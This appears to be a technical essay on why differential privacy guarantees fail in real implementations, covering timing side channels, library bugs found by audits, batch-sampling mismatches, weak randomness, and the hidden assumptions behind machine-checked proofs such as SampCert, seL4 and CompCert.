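Some discrete samplers leak information through their running time because larger noise takes longer to generate. One simple way to draw whole-number noise is to toss a biased coin until it lands heads and use the number of tosses as the noise. If the hospital publishes 12, the noise was 2 if the true count is 10 and 1 if it is 11, so anyone who could count the tosses could work out the true count.

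*Are We There Yet?* examined two such samplers. The code that Canonne and colleagues released with their work on discrete Gaussian noise tossed coins in this way. Google's library used a search that took longer to reach rarer values, which are the larger ones. In both, the average running time increased linearly with the size of the noise. In Canonne and colleagues' sampler, the leak was in the inner loop that produces candidate values. They had considered the timing of a different step, in which the sampler sometimes rejects a candidate and tries again, and argued that the time this takes is unrelated to the value it finally accepts.

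The attacks built on this are less convincing than the mechanism. For Laplace noise with a scale of 1, the attacker guessed the exact size of the noise from one timing in 42.1% of trials. The paper's baseline is 10%, for a random guess among ten sizes. But at that scale the noise is zero about 46% of the time, so an attacker who always guessed zero would do slightly better.

The main experiment has a similar weakness. The attacker saw a noisy sum and the time it took, and had to decide which of two neighbouring datasets had produced it. The success rate was 69.15% at an epsilon of 1 and rose to 99.65% at higher values, up to an epsilon of 10. Now consider an attacker who ignores the time and picks the dataset whose exact sum is closer to the published one. This attacker is wrong only if the noise pushes the answer more than halfway towards the other sum, so the success rate is

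$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\varepsilon/2},$$

which is 69.7% at an epsilon of 1 and 99.7% at 10. The experiment therefore doesn't show that timing helped the attacker at all.

The link between time and noise is still a flaw, because it gives an observer information that the privacy proof leaves out. An observer who could follow the program instruction by instruction could count the tosses directly. The paper suggests waiting until a fixed time has passed before releasing any noise. For the private sum, a limit of 41 microseconds increased the running time by 10.5%. Draws that take longer than the limit count as failures and add to delta.

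### Counting time as an output

Another response is to change the definition. Let $Y$ and $T$ be a program's output and running time on one dataset, and $Y'$ and $T'$ the same quantities on a neighbouring one. The program has *joint output/timing privacy* if, for every set $S$ of pairs of outputs and times,

$$\Pr[(Y, T) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[(Y', T') \in S] + \delta.$$

This definition is the ordinary differential privacy inequality with running time added to the outputs. Ratliff and Vadhan (2024) take it from earlier work by Ben Dov and colleagues. In *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, they give an example of why it has to cover the output and the running time together. A program holds one secret bit and returns either the bit or its opposite, with equal probability. It takes 6 instructions to return the bit and 7 to return the opposite. Whatever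 the bit is, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the time is equally likely to be 6 or 7 instructions, so neither reveals the bit on its own. But an output of 1 after 7 instructions means that the bit is 0.

Their own definition requires that, for any given output, the running time has nearly the same distribution on neighbouring datasets. An engineer can then pay for output privacy with accuracy and for timing privacy with delay. The method copies the Laplace mechanism. First the engineer finds $t$, the most that one person's record can change the running time. For a simple summing program, one extra record adds 3 instructions. The program then waits for a random time before it releases the answer. The delay comes from a discrete Laplace distribution centred on some number $\mu$, with negative values replaced by zero and very large ones by an upper limit. Because a program cannot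 release its answer before it has computed it, the delay can never be negative, and this makes a positive delta necessary:

$$\delta = 2e^{-\varepsilon(\mu - t)/t}.$$

When $t$ is 3 and epsilon is 1, a delay centred on 47 instructions brings delta below one in a million. Padding every run to the longest possible time would usually add much more delay and require a public limit on the size of the dataset.

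The method also restricts which algorithms can be used. If each record can add only a fixed amount of time, the total running time can grow no faster than the number of records. This rules out general sorting, and therefore some standard ways of computing a private median. Timing privacy, as defined, also may not survive post-processing. A program that prints the whole dataset has perfect timing privacy, because its running time adds nothing to what the output already reveals. If a later step deletes the output, the running time may still reveal the data.

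The largest gap is between the number of instructions a program executes and the time it takes to run. Ratliff and Vadhan prove their results for an idealized computer on which every instruction takes one unit of time, but on a real processor, a single subnormal number made a multiplication about 50 times slower. They added a prototype to the OpenDP library, but they say it gives no guarantee against someone who measures actual running time. They do argue that engineers would need only an upper limit on how much one record can change the running time, which may be feasible to estimate on real hardware.

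The choice of idealized computer can determine what is possible. Ratliff and Vadhan (2025), in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, studied the case where delta must be zero and the number of records is secret. On an empty dataset, a program usually stops after a few steps. When delta is zero, any combination of output and running time that is possible on one dataset must also be possible after adding a record, and therefore after adding any number of records. So even with a million records, the program must sometimes stop just as early and give one of the same few answers, which are useless if its task is to estimate the number of records.

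How often the answer must be useless depends on where the randomness comes from. If the computer can only toss coins, a few steps allow only a few tosses, so the probability of a useless answer cannot fall below some constant, however large the dataset. If the computer is given the number of records $n$ and can draw a random whole number from any range in one step, that probability can shrink like $1/n^c$ for a constant $c$. Ratliff and Vadhan constructed programs for both cases.

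*Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Near-Linear Deterministic Time* (Kerschbaum, Lee and Wu, 2025) treats the easier case in which the number of records is public. Its algorithm publishes private counts for very large sets of categories, such as all web addresses of up to 20 characters. The running time is fixed and grows almost in proportion to the number of records, whereas the best earlier fixed-time method needed roughly the square of that number. The noise sampler also takes a fixed number of steps for each draw after an initial set-up.

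The sampler draws its noise by looking up table entries at random positions. The proof assumes that every memory access takes the same time, but real processors read cached data faster. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker who can monitor the cache may learn which table entries a sampler reads, and so learn about the noise. Making the sampler run for a fixed number of steps is therefore not enough against such an attacker.

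### Who can measure the time?

One could object that a remote analyst cannot measure such small differences. Haeberlen and colleagues dismissed the variation that remained in Fuzz for this reason, saying it was too small to measure across a wide-area network in the few attempts a privacy budget allows.

The objection holds for some uses of differential privacy. A statistical office that computes its tables once and publishes them months later reveals no useful running time. The objection also partly applies to the attack on discrete samplers, where the timing differences are only microseconds. *Are We There Yet?* mentions a technique that uses simultaneous requests to reduce network interference, but its measurements came from a processor core running no other programs. Repeating the query does not help the attacker much, because each run draws new noise and the attacker gets only one timing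 of each draw.

The objection is much weaker when analysts write their own queries, because they can make the timing difference larger. The attack on Fuzz turned slow additions into a gap of 0.18 seconds, which Andrysco and colleagues consider clearly visible over a network. An analyst can also repeat the query and average the times. The privacy budget may do little to stop this, because an analyst can give each query a tiny epsilon, as Mironov did with PINQ. Ratliff and Vadhan cite several precedents from cryptography, in which attackers recovered private keys from remote web servers by timing them.

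Kirschte and colleagues consider an organisation that trains a model on a rented server whose operator may be hostile. The program runs in a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that isolates it from the rest of the server, but the operator can still time it precisely. They trained a type of private decision-tree model 500 times on a dataset of three records and 500 times on a neighbouring dataset, with a claimed epsilon of 0.1. A rule that told the datasets apart only by whether training took longer than 2.64 seconds had a true positive rate of 29% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The false positive rate corresponds to a single run, so it is uncertain, but even a rate of 1% would imply a real epsilon above 3. One record more or less affects the running time unusually strongly when there are only three, but the guarantee is supposed to cover small datasets too.

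Training on more records takes longer, so Kirschte and colleagues conclude that no system can remove this leak completely while keeping the number of records secret. They limit it by adding a random number of placeholder records before training, about 10,000 on average for an epsilon of 0.001 and a tiny delta. They also rewrote the training program so that its steps do not depend on the data, using an adapted version of Andrysco and colleagues' arithmetic library. They checked the compiled program with a tool that looks for timing leaks. Their proof that the placeholders limit the leak also assumes an idealized computer.

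Kirschte and colleagues also found a timing leak in ElephantDP, an earlier defence for the privacy budget. The server's operator controls the disk on which the program saves its remaining budget, so they could restore an old copy, run the same query again with new noise, and average the answers. ElephantDP prevents this by checking a counter in protected storage, which it updates after each computation and before it releases the answer. But the operator can start a query, time it, and shut the program down before it updates the counter. They can repeat this without limit, collecting a new timing each time without receiving another answer. Kirschte and colleagues instead update the protected record before the computation starts, and any rerun after a crash uses the same random numbers.

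A designer who checks a repair against a model can easily shift the problem to something the model leaves out. In a model that ignores running time, a loop of random length causes no privacy loss, so it looked like a harmless way to avoid rounding errors. ElephantDP likewise limited how many answers the operator could obtain, but not how many computations the operator could time.

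## Which parts of a private system are trusted without proof?

The Laplace theorem starts from a query of known sensitivity, so the trusted computing base includes nearly all the code that surrounds the noise. Suppose the hospital publishes the total of its patients' incomes, each capped at 100,000, with an epsilon of 1. The guarantee depends on at least seven parts of the system:

| Part | What the proof takes for granted | What happens if this is false |
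|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | Nobody can predict the noise | An attacker subtracts the noise and gets the exact total |
| Cleaning and capping | No income in the sum exceeds 100,000 | An income of 10 million moves the total 100 times as far as the noise allows for |
| Declared sensitivity | It is at least as large as the real one | The real epsilon grows in proportion |
| Neighbouring relation | Every part of the system uses the same one | The real epsilon may double, or the number of patients may leak |
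| Noise scale | It equals the sensitivity divided by epsilon | The total has too little noise, or none |
| Budget accounting | It counts every use of the data | The real total epsilon exceeds the reported one |
| All other code | It does not depend on the raw data | The program's choice of steps reveals facts about patients |

Errors in these parts are hard to notice, because the program keeps running and a total with too little noise still looks plausible.

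### Recording one run and replaying it

Cebere and colleagues built a test for such errors. It runs a program on two neighbouring datasets and checks that the numbers that go into each noise function differ between the runs by no more than the declared sensitivity. It also checks that everything outside the noise functions, including the program's settings and the order of its steps, is the same in both runs.

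For example, a program might count records, double the count and add Laplace noise. Doubling raises the sensitivity to 2, but the programmer has declared it as 1. On a dataset of three records, the noise function receives 6 and returns, say, 6.8. The tool records both numbers, along with the declared sensitivity, the noise scale and the state of the random-number generator. It then runs the program on four records. The noise function now receives 8, but the tool makes it return the recorded 6.8 instead of drawing new noise. The inputs 6 and 8 differ by 2, more than the declared 1, so the tool reports an error and identifies the call that caused it.

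Freezing the noise matters because later steps may depend on earlier noisy answers. For example, a program might use a noisy count to decide how finely to divide a histogram. With fresh noise, the two runs could then diverge even if the program had no privacy bug. If both runs continue from the same noisy answer of 6.8, any later difference outside the noise functions must come from the raw data.

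The test needs only two runs, whereas a statistical audit of a whole program may need a huge number. But it assumes without proof that the noise functions and the rules for adding up their epsilons are correct. If developers do not trust a noise function, a second version of the tool runs it many times on the two recorded inputs and estimates its privacy loss. In *Research post*, a plain-language account of the work, Erb and Fitzsimons say that a few thousand samples are enough for a mechanism as simple as the Laplace mechanism.

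### What the audit found

The published paper reports 13 violations in 12 libraries, but its results table lists only 12 errors: three in sensitivity, three in noise and six in code that should not depend on the data. The total is 13 if two faulty branches in one library are counted separately. One of the errors does not weaken privacy, so there are 11 or 12 real violations. A talk based on the paper reports 13 bugs in 11 libraries. The exact number matters little because the researchers generally stopped at the first error they found in each implementation.

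SmartNoise, a toolkit from Microsoft and the OpenDP project, has a function that its private logistic regression uses to compute covariance, a measure of how pairs of columns vary together. The function caps extreme values and stores the result as `newdata`, but then computes the covariance from `data`, the original records. The declared sensitivity assumes capped values, but without the cap, one extreme record can make the real sensitivity arbitrarily large.

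Synthcity generates synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. One of its algorithms, PrivBayes, sets the scale of its Laplace noise to

$$\frac{2(d-K)}{n\,\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of columns, $n$ is the number of records and $K$ limits how many other columns each column can depend on. With 10 columns, 1,000 records, an epsilon of 1 and $K$ at 2, the scale is 0.016. The code also accepts a $K$ of 10, which makes the scale zero, and the program then uses the true values without any noise.

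MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine may run two private procedures on the same numeric column, one to estimate its range and one to find its common values. Each spends the full epsilon, but the engine counts only one of them. A column with a reported epsilon of 1 can therefore have a real epsilon of 2, which raises the permitted ratio from 2.7 to 7.4. The engine also uses raw data to decide which procedures to run. For instance, it checks whether the column has fewer than a set number of distinct values, such as 100. If one person's record moves the column across that threshold, the engine runs different procedures.

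Opacus, Meta's library for private training of neural networks, divides each noisy sum of gradients by an expected batch size, which it calculates from the exact number of training records. Its guarantee covers adding or removing a record, so the number of records is private too. If all the records fit in one batch, the program divides by 10 for a dataset of 10 records and by 11 for a neighbouring dataset with one more, which makes the noise 10% larger for the smaller dataset. A gradient can contain thousands of noisy numbers, probably enough for an attacker to measure that difference. With 100,000 records, the difference would be only 0.001%. If the guarantee covered replacing a record instead, neighbouring datasets would be the same size and the same code would be harmless. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, but the developers had not fixed it.

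The error that does not weaken privacy is in SmartNoise SQL, which answers database queries. Its formula for the total epsilon of many queries should contain $\log(1/\delta)$, but the code uses $1/\delta$. For a delta of one in a million, the code uses 1,000,000 instead of about 14. The result is so large that the program always falls back on a simpler formula, which overstates the privacy loss. Analysts therefore run out of privacy budget sooner than they need to.

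Several of the remaining errors involve facts that the user should supply but the library reads from private data. The dpmm library uses the largest value in each column to work out the column's range. IBM's diffprivlib takes the categories for its logistic regression from the private data. If the hospital trained this model to predict diagnoses, a single patient with a rare disease would add a category.

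The audit found no errors in JAX-Privacy, PipelineDP, the clustering code in Google's library or OpenDP's versions of two algorithms for synthetic data. An earlier version of the paper also listed TensorFlow Privacy among them. These results cover only the parts tested. OpenDP passed in February 2026, a month before its developers removed the faulty division from its Laplace sampler. The record-and-replay test had little chance of finding that fault because by default it assumes the noise functions are correct.

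A clean result also applies only to the pairs of datasets that the tester tried and the paths that the program took on them. Most of the test data were small artificial tables, with some extreme values added to provoke errors. Developers have to mark by hand which values should stay the same, so they can overlook one. The tool must also restore the random-number generator to an earlier state, which is easy in most Python code but not with hardware generators or programs spread across many machines, so the audit left out distributed systems such as Tumult Analytics.

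When the tool reports an error, the evidence is strong because anyone can inspect the specific line or call it identifies. An error doesn't mean that anyone's data leaked, and some errors matter only for unusual data or settings. But the researchers needed only a few days to audit code they had not written, which suggests such errors are common. Erb and Fitzsimons report that the maintainers of several libraries have agreed to add the tests to their routine checks.

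Closed systems can have similar problems. Apple has claimed since 2016 that differential privacy protects the analytics it collects from devices. *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework* (Chourasia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports implementation bugs and misconfigurations in the software behind that claim.

### One library in detail

Diffprivlib imitates popular Python tools for data analysis, which makes it easy to learn. In *Don't use diffprivlib*, Desfontaines reviewed its simpler functions by hand and advised most people to avoid the library. He discloses that he maintains a competing library, but readers can check most of his examples in the public code.

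He found that the library does not state which neighbouring relation it uses and that its functions seem to rely on different ones. The `mean` function divides a noisy sum by the exact number of records, which is safe only if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record. The `histogram` function adds noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ to each bar, which is enough only if they differ by adding or removing one. Replacing a record can lower one bar by 1 and raise another by 1, a total change of 2, so the histogram's real epsilon under replacement is twice the stated one. A user who combines the two functions therefore does not get the stated epsilon under either relation.

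The `histogram` function also lets users give some records more weight, but it does not adjust the sensitivity to match. A record with a weight of 5 can change a bar by 5, while the noise is only enough to hide a change of 1.

Other errors involve data that the textbook formulas ignore. Computers use the special value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results, and some datasets use it for missing values, such as the result of a test that a patient has not had yet. A single NaN makes diffprivlib's median function return NaN every time, without any noise. The library's size limits also leak information. Given one 0 and 2,982 ones, the median function always returned a value, but with one more 1 it always crashed. Anyone who can see whether the program crashed can tell these neighbouring datasets apart with certainty, so no finite epsilon describes the privacy loss.

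Cebere and colleagues found that NaN and infinite values caused problems in most of the libraries they tried. A typical program clips a value by checking whether it is above the upper limit or below the lower one. Both checks are false for NaN, so the program leaves it unchanged. Only Google's library handled NaN and infinite values correctly throughout.

They also found an error in diffprivlib's linear regression, which Desfontaines had not reviewed. To calculate a sensitivity, the code should square the larger of a column's two limits in absolute value, but it uses the lower limit twice. For a column that runs from 0 to 100, the sensitivity should be 10,000, but the code calculates 0 and therefore adds no noise to that term.

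The same audit reported no problem in the histogram function. Either the maintainers had already fixed the problems that Desfontaines described, or the test cases did not include weights and replaced records. If the problems were still there, the audit shows that a function can pass testing and still be flawed.

The maintainers replied to Desfontaines that they had never meant diffprivlib for production use as it stands, and they changed its description to make this clearer. That is reasonable for a teaching tool, but researchers also cite the library widely, and another project copied its defence against floating-point attacks after Desfontaines had broken it.

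### Batches drawn one way and analysed another

A program can work as its programmer intended and still not match the theorem. Private training processes its data in batches, and the standard theorem assumes *Poisson subsampling*, in which the program tosses a biased coin for every record to decide whether to include it in each batch. Alice's record might appear in one batch, in several or in none. Because an attacker does not know which batches used her record, the theorem gives a much smaller epsilon than the noise alone would justify.

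Most software instead shuffles the records once and cuts the list into batches of equal size. This is faster because picking records at random from a very large dataset means repeatedly fetching them from disk, and machine-learning hardware works best with batches of a fixed size. "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy", the 2016 paper that introduced the standard analysis, says that it shuffled the records in practice but assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier.

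In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated how much the guarantee changes when shuffling replaces Poisson subsampling. They considered 10,000 batches that together cover the dataset once, a delta of one in a million, and noise with a standard deviation of half the largest contribution one record can make. Epsilon is below 1.96 under Poisson subsampling, above 10.994 with shuffling, and about 10.997 with no shuffling. Shuffling therefore gave almost none of the expected benefit, and the permitted ratio rose from about 7 to almost 60,000.

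The difference comes from the other people's records. Suppose every other record contributes −1 to its batch's sum, and Alice's contributes 1, or 0 if a blank record replaces it. If each batch has exactly 100 records, every exact sum is −100 except in one batch, where it is −98 with Alice's record or −99 with the blank. An attacker who sees all the noisy sums can look for one that stands out. With Poisson subsampling, knowing which other records are in a batch reveals nothing about whether Alice's is in it.

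These figures describe a worst case, in which the attacker sees the noisy sum for every batch and all the other records make Alice easier to expose. The analysis also covers only one pass through the data, but real training usually makes several. Shuffling is not always worse than Poisson subsampling, since it needs a smaller delta when epsilon is large enough.

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gap appears in actual training. They trained a small image classifier with shuffled batches and reported epsilon as if they had used Poisson subsampling. At a claimed epsilon of 1, they measured a privacy loss of at least 3.46 with batches of 100 images. With batches of 1,000, they measured 0.96, consistent with the claim. Across their experiments, the real loss was up to four times the claimed loss.

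Some programs do not shuffle the data properly. Annamalai and colleagues found two shortcuts, partial shuffling and forming the batches before shuffling, in 2.6% of public code repositories for non-private training. At a claimed epsilon of 0.1, these shortcuts led to measured privacy losses of 0.29 and 1.00. The researchers say they could often detect gaps only with small batches and fairly strong attackers. The practical risk may therefore be modest for large models, but the reported epsilon is supposed to cover those attackers too.

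The mismatch was publicly known. TensorFlow Privacy includes a reminder that its calculation assumes Poisson subsampling, and Opacus offers Poisson subsampling as an option. But *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) describes Poisson subsampling as rarely implemented, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling instead. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses shuffling directly because practical systems use it. The record-and-replay test would probably miss this problem, since it assumes that the accounting rules suit the program.

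### Where the random bits come from

All the proofs so far assume truly random noise. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel and Leclerc, 2020) describes how the US Census Bureau supplied it for the 2020 census. The census records fit in a few tens of gigabytes, but the Bureau needed about 90 terabytes of random bytes because the amount depends on the number of statistics the system has to protect.

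In practice, computers produce this much randomness with a pseudo-random generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. The standard definition of differential privacy covers attackers with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible seed, so the real epsilon may be larger than claimed. A weaker definition covers only attackers with realistic computing power. Switching to it is probably harmless with a good cryptographic generator, but the hospital would then be relying on a different theorem and on the security of the generator.

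A poor seed is a more practical danger. Linux makes a seed from unpredictable events such as keystrokes, mouse movements and delays in reading from disks. A server in a data centre has no keyboard or mouse, and solid-state drives have predictable delays. Linux can also save a seed when it shuts down and use it at the next start, but the Bureau's rented servers were copies of one master image, so they could not each have their own saved seed.

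If two copies started in the same state, they could draw the same noise. Suppose one machine publishes the hospital's count with Alice as 12.3, and another publishes the count without her as 11.3. Anyone who knows that the noise was the same can subtract one count from the other and learn that she has the diagnosis. This risk was probably small for the Bureau. Garfinkel and Leclerc cite a detailed study that found Linux collects enough randomness soon after starting if the machine has a precise clock, and they confirmed that the Bureau's servers had one.

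Intel processors can generate random numbers from electrical noise, and the Bureau first planned to rely on this source alone. Outside reviewers objected to a single point of failure. Nobody can easily inspect the circuit, and software generators had failed before. In one study of products certified to use a standard generator, researchers found 12 whose makers had written the secret key into the code. The Bureau decided to combine Intel's numbers with those from Linux and use the result to seed a cryptographic generator. (An official had also suggested lava lamps, which at least one internet company uses for this purpose, but the Bureau's fire-safety rules prohibit them.)

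Most of the evidence for this danger comes from cryptography. *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) notes that earlier work had studied weak randomness in theory but had not measured its effect on real implementations. Predictable noise would be hard to spot because it can look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed.

### Noise or surrounding code?

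Cebere and colleagues marked 12 errors in their audit, none of which is in the code that draws the noise. They classed three as noise errors, but two of these are mistakes in adding up the privacy budget and the third is in Synthcity's formula for the noise scale. By this count, 11 of the 12 errors are in the surrounding code, or all 12 if choosing the scale counts as part of it.

The audit overstates the difference, because its main test assumes the noise functions are correct and checks only the other code. Mironov attacked the noise directly and broke all four systems he examined, and Haney and colleagues later did the same to three libraries that had added defences. A flaw in a noise function can affect every answer a library gives, while Synthcity's noise disappears only at one setting. Most of the distinct mistakes are probably in the surrounding code, but flaws in the noise may have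 affected as many releases or more.

Repairs to a sampler also last longer than repairs to the code around it. Many applications can share one carefully checked sampler, but programmers write new surrounding code for each application and can introduce errors when they move that code to another library. For example, JAM, an algorithm for synthetic data, chooses which statistics to measure by comparing two error scores. Replacing one record can change each score by 2 in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 4. The original research code used 4, but the version in the Private-PGM library uses a smaller value.

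## Would machine-checked proofs have prevented these failures?

Attempting a machine-checked proof of Private-PGM's own code would have exposed the wrong sensitivity in JAM. If a program scales its noise to a sensitivity that is too small, the privacy inequality is false for some pairs of datasets, so no valid proof of it exists. Other failures could have occurred despite such a proof, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and ignore running time.

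### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Take the simulated coin in discrete samplers, which counts as heads if the number of tosses up to the first tails is odd. The tosses have heads probabilities $x$, $x/2$, $x/3$ and so on, so the first $n$ all land heads with probability $x^n/n!$, and the probability of an odd number is

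$$(1 - x) + \left(\frac{x^2}{2!} - \frac{x^3}{3!}\right) + \dots = e^{-x}.$$

Most readers would accept this argument on paper. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author must also prove that the sum converges and that the loop stops with probability one. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how the author found the steps.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof, written in Lean, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it. Three days later a programmer traced the result to a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows another bogus proof, which Lean marked as checked because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. An honest author would probably never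 hit such a bug, but the danger is greater when whoever writes the proof gains from approval even if the theorem is false.

A working proof-assistant kernel checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem means what people think it means. For example, if the definition of neighbouring datasets only allows replacing a record, a correct proof of differential privacy does not guarantee that the number of records stays private.

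Running code depends on more than the kernel and the definitions. The compression program lean-zip comes with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte returns the original. In 2026 the blog kirancodes.me reported that an AI agent had run more than 105 million automated tests on lean-zip over a weekend. The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, but they did find a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in the Lean runtime, which supports compiled Lean programs. They also found a way for an attacker to make lean-zip unusable. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it gives no assurance about a malicious file.

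### SampCert

SampCert applies this method to differential privacy. Jean-Baptiste Tristan, Markus de Medeiros and others wrote more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof for it, covering discrete Laplace and Gaussian samplers and the rules for combining private mechanisms. According to its entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, it also includes some verified private queries. Amazon uses SampCert in AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy, part of a service that lets companies analyse shared data without showing each other the raw records.

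The samplers draw integers, which rules out the floating-point flaws that Mironov exploited. Someone still has to prove both that a sampler gives each integer the right probability and that noise with those probabilities is private. For Laplace noise, the second proof is the short argument about distances from 10 and 11, but for Gaussian noise it is harder.

The discrete Gaussian gives each integer $k$ a probability proportional to $e^{-(k-c)^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $c$ is the true count and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. SampCert's results for it use *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, a variant that limits an average of the probability ratios instead of the largest one. If $P$ and $Q$ are the output probabilities on two neighbouring datasets, the privacy loss is at most $\rho$ when, for every $\alpha > 1$,

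$$\sum_k P(k)^{\alpha}\, Q(k)^{1-\alpha} \;\le\; e^{\alpha(\alpha-1)\rho}.$$

These losses add up over several analyses, as epsilons do. For two counts that differ by 1, expanding the squares turns the left-hand side into

$$e^{\alpha(\alpha-1)/2\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{\sum_k e^{-(k-\alpha)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

The first factor is the bound for ordinary Gaussian noise, with $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. In the continuous case, integrals replace the sums, and the fraction equals 1 because shifting a curve sideways does not change the area under it. But shifting the curve can change its sum over the integers, which for $\sigma = 1/2$ is about 1.271 when the curve is centred on an integer and about 1.235 when it is centred halfway between two.

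The privacy bound would fail if any shift could make the sum larger than it is at a shift of zero. The Poisson summation formula, a result from Fourier analysis, rules this out. It rewrites the sum as a constant plus cosine waves in the shift, all with positive coefficients, so every wave peaks at a shift of zero. The fraction therefore never exceeds 1, and the discrete noise is as private as continuous noise by this measure. SampCert's developers could take the formula from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where the kernel had already checked it.

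The theorems are about Lean code, but Amazon's servers run a translation of the verified samplers, produced by a program called an *extractor* that SampCert's developers wrote. The developers of Lean (2026) note in a presentation that the deployed code bypasses the Lean compiler, so its users trust the extractor instead. This probably avoids some faults in Lean's runtime, such as the one that the lean-zip tests found. But a translation mistake could change the samplers' probabilities while every theorem remained true, and the extracted program still needs its own compiler or interpreter.

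A theorem about output probabilities also doesn't cover running time. Canonne and colleagues' sampler could satisfy such a theorem even though it took longer to draw larger noise. The proof also has to assume that the random bits are uniform and independent, so it doesn't protect against two servers starting from the same seed.

### seL4 and its published assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Klein (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that its C code matches a formal specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware were all correct.

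The seL4 project now publishes its proofs' remaining assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and that devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite seL4. Their treatment of virtual memory relies on a list of conditions that people, not the proof assistant, judged to be complete. For some processors, the proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct, because another tool checks the compiled program against the C code.

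One assumption is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 developers write, "We know this not to be the case." In slides, the research organisation NICTA (2013) had already stated that the information-flow theorem, which covers 8,830 lines of C, excludes timing channels. Five years later, researchers published Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets through features that make processors fast.

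Spectre-type attacks work because programs share hardware even when they share no memory. When one program reads its own memory, it changes what is in the processor's cache, and the next program can time its own reads to infer what the first one did. The proof that secrets do not leak remains valid for the channels in its model, but it does not give users secrecy from every program on the machine. The proofs that the code matches its specification and that one program cannot tamper with another do not depend on the model including every channel.

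The seL4 researchers are trying to bring timing into the proof. They plan to give each program its own part of the cache where possible. Otherwise, seL4 would clear the shared hardware before switching programs and wait until a fixed time. *Time Protection*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, describes complete protection as impossible on present hardware. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction to clear many of the relevant components. Cheshire, an open processor design, now has the missing features. The proofs are still in progress and will hold only on hardware that meets a new, stricter contract.

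Sison also describes a gap at the other end of the proof. Programmers learn what each seL4 function does from the reference manual, but nobody has fully proved that the formal specification implies the manual's descriptions. For example, the description of a function that waits for another program's signal covers everything that may happen during the wait, whereas the existing theorems cover single calls.

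### Compilers and distributed systems

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random programs that each had only one correct result, compiled them with several compilers and compared the compiled programs' output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers.

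Researchers found six similar bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in an early stage that its correctness proof did not cover. One version compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true, into code that returned false. The main developer then extended the proof to cover this kind of type conversion.

Two further bugs came from the proof's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The proof did cover this part of the compiler, and the bugs did no harm only because the assembler, which processes the compiler's output, checked the range and rejected the instruction.

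After the fixes, Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing the development version of CompCert and found no wrong-code errors, though they found some in every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, but the random test programs contained no floating-point numbers, which caused many of the privacy failures.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers stay consistent, and found none. They found 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk, two in specifications and three in verification tools.

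Many of the bugs in the connecting layer came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. A system called Verdi treated each read from the network as a whole request, and crashed when a read returned only part of one. It also erased its old backup before safely writing the new one. Another Verdi bug was in code that a tool had generated from a verified function. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory for its nested calls, a limit the proof had not modelled.

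The other bugs show how a proof can succeed when it should fail. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that removed duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. In another IronFleet bug, the build tool misread the verifier's output when the underlying prover crashed, and reported success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. An incompatible library in IronFleet's own download caused such a crash.

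For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger, had many more users and came from different kinds of teams. Jones objected in a 2017 mailing list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the useful comparison is between proof and other techniques given the same resources. Neither study makes that comparison, so neither shows that proof is the best use of a developer's time.

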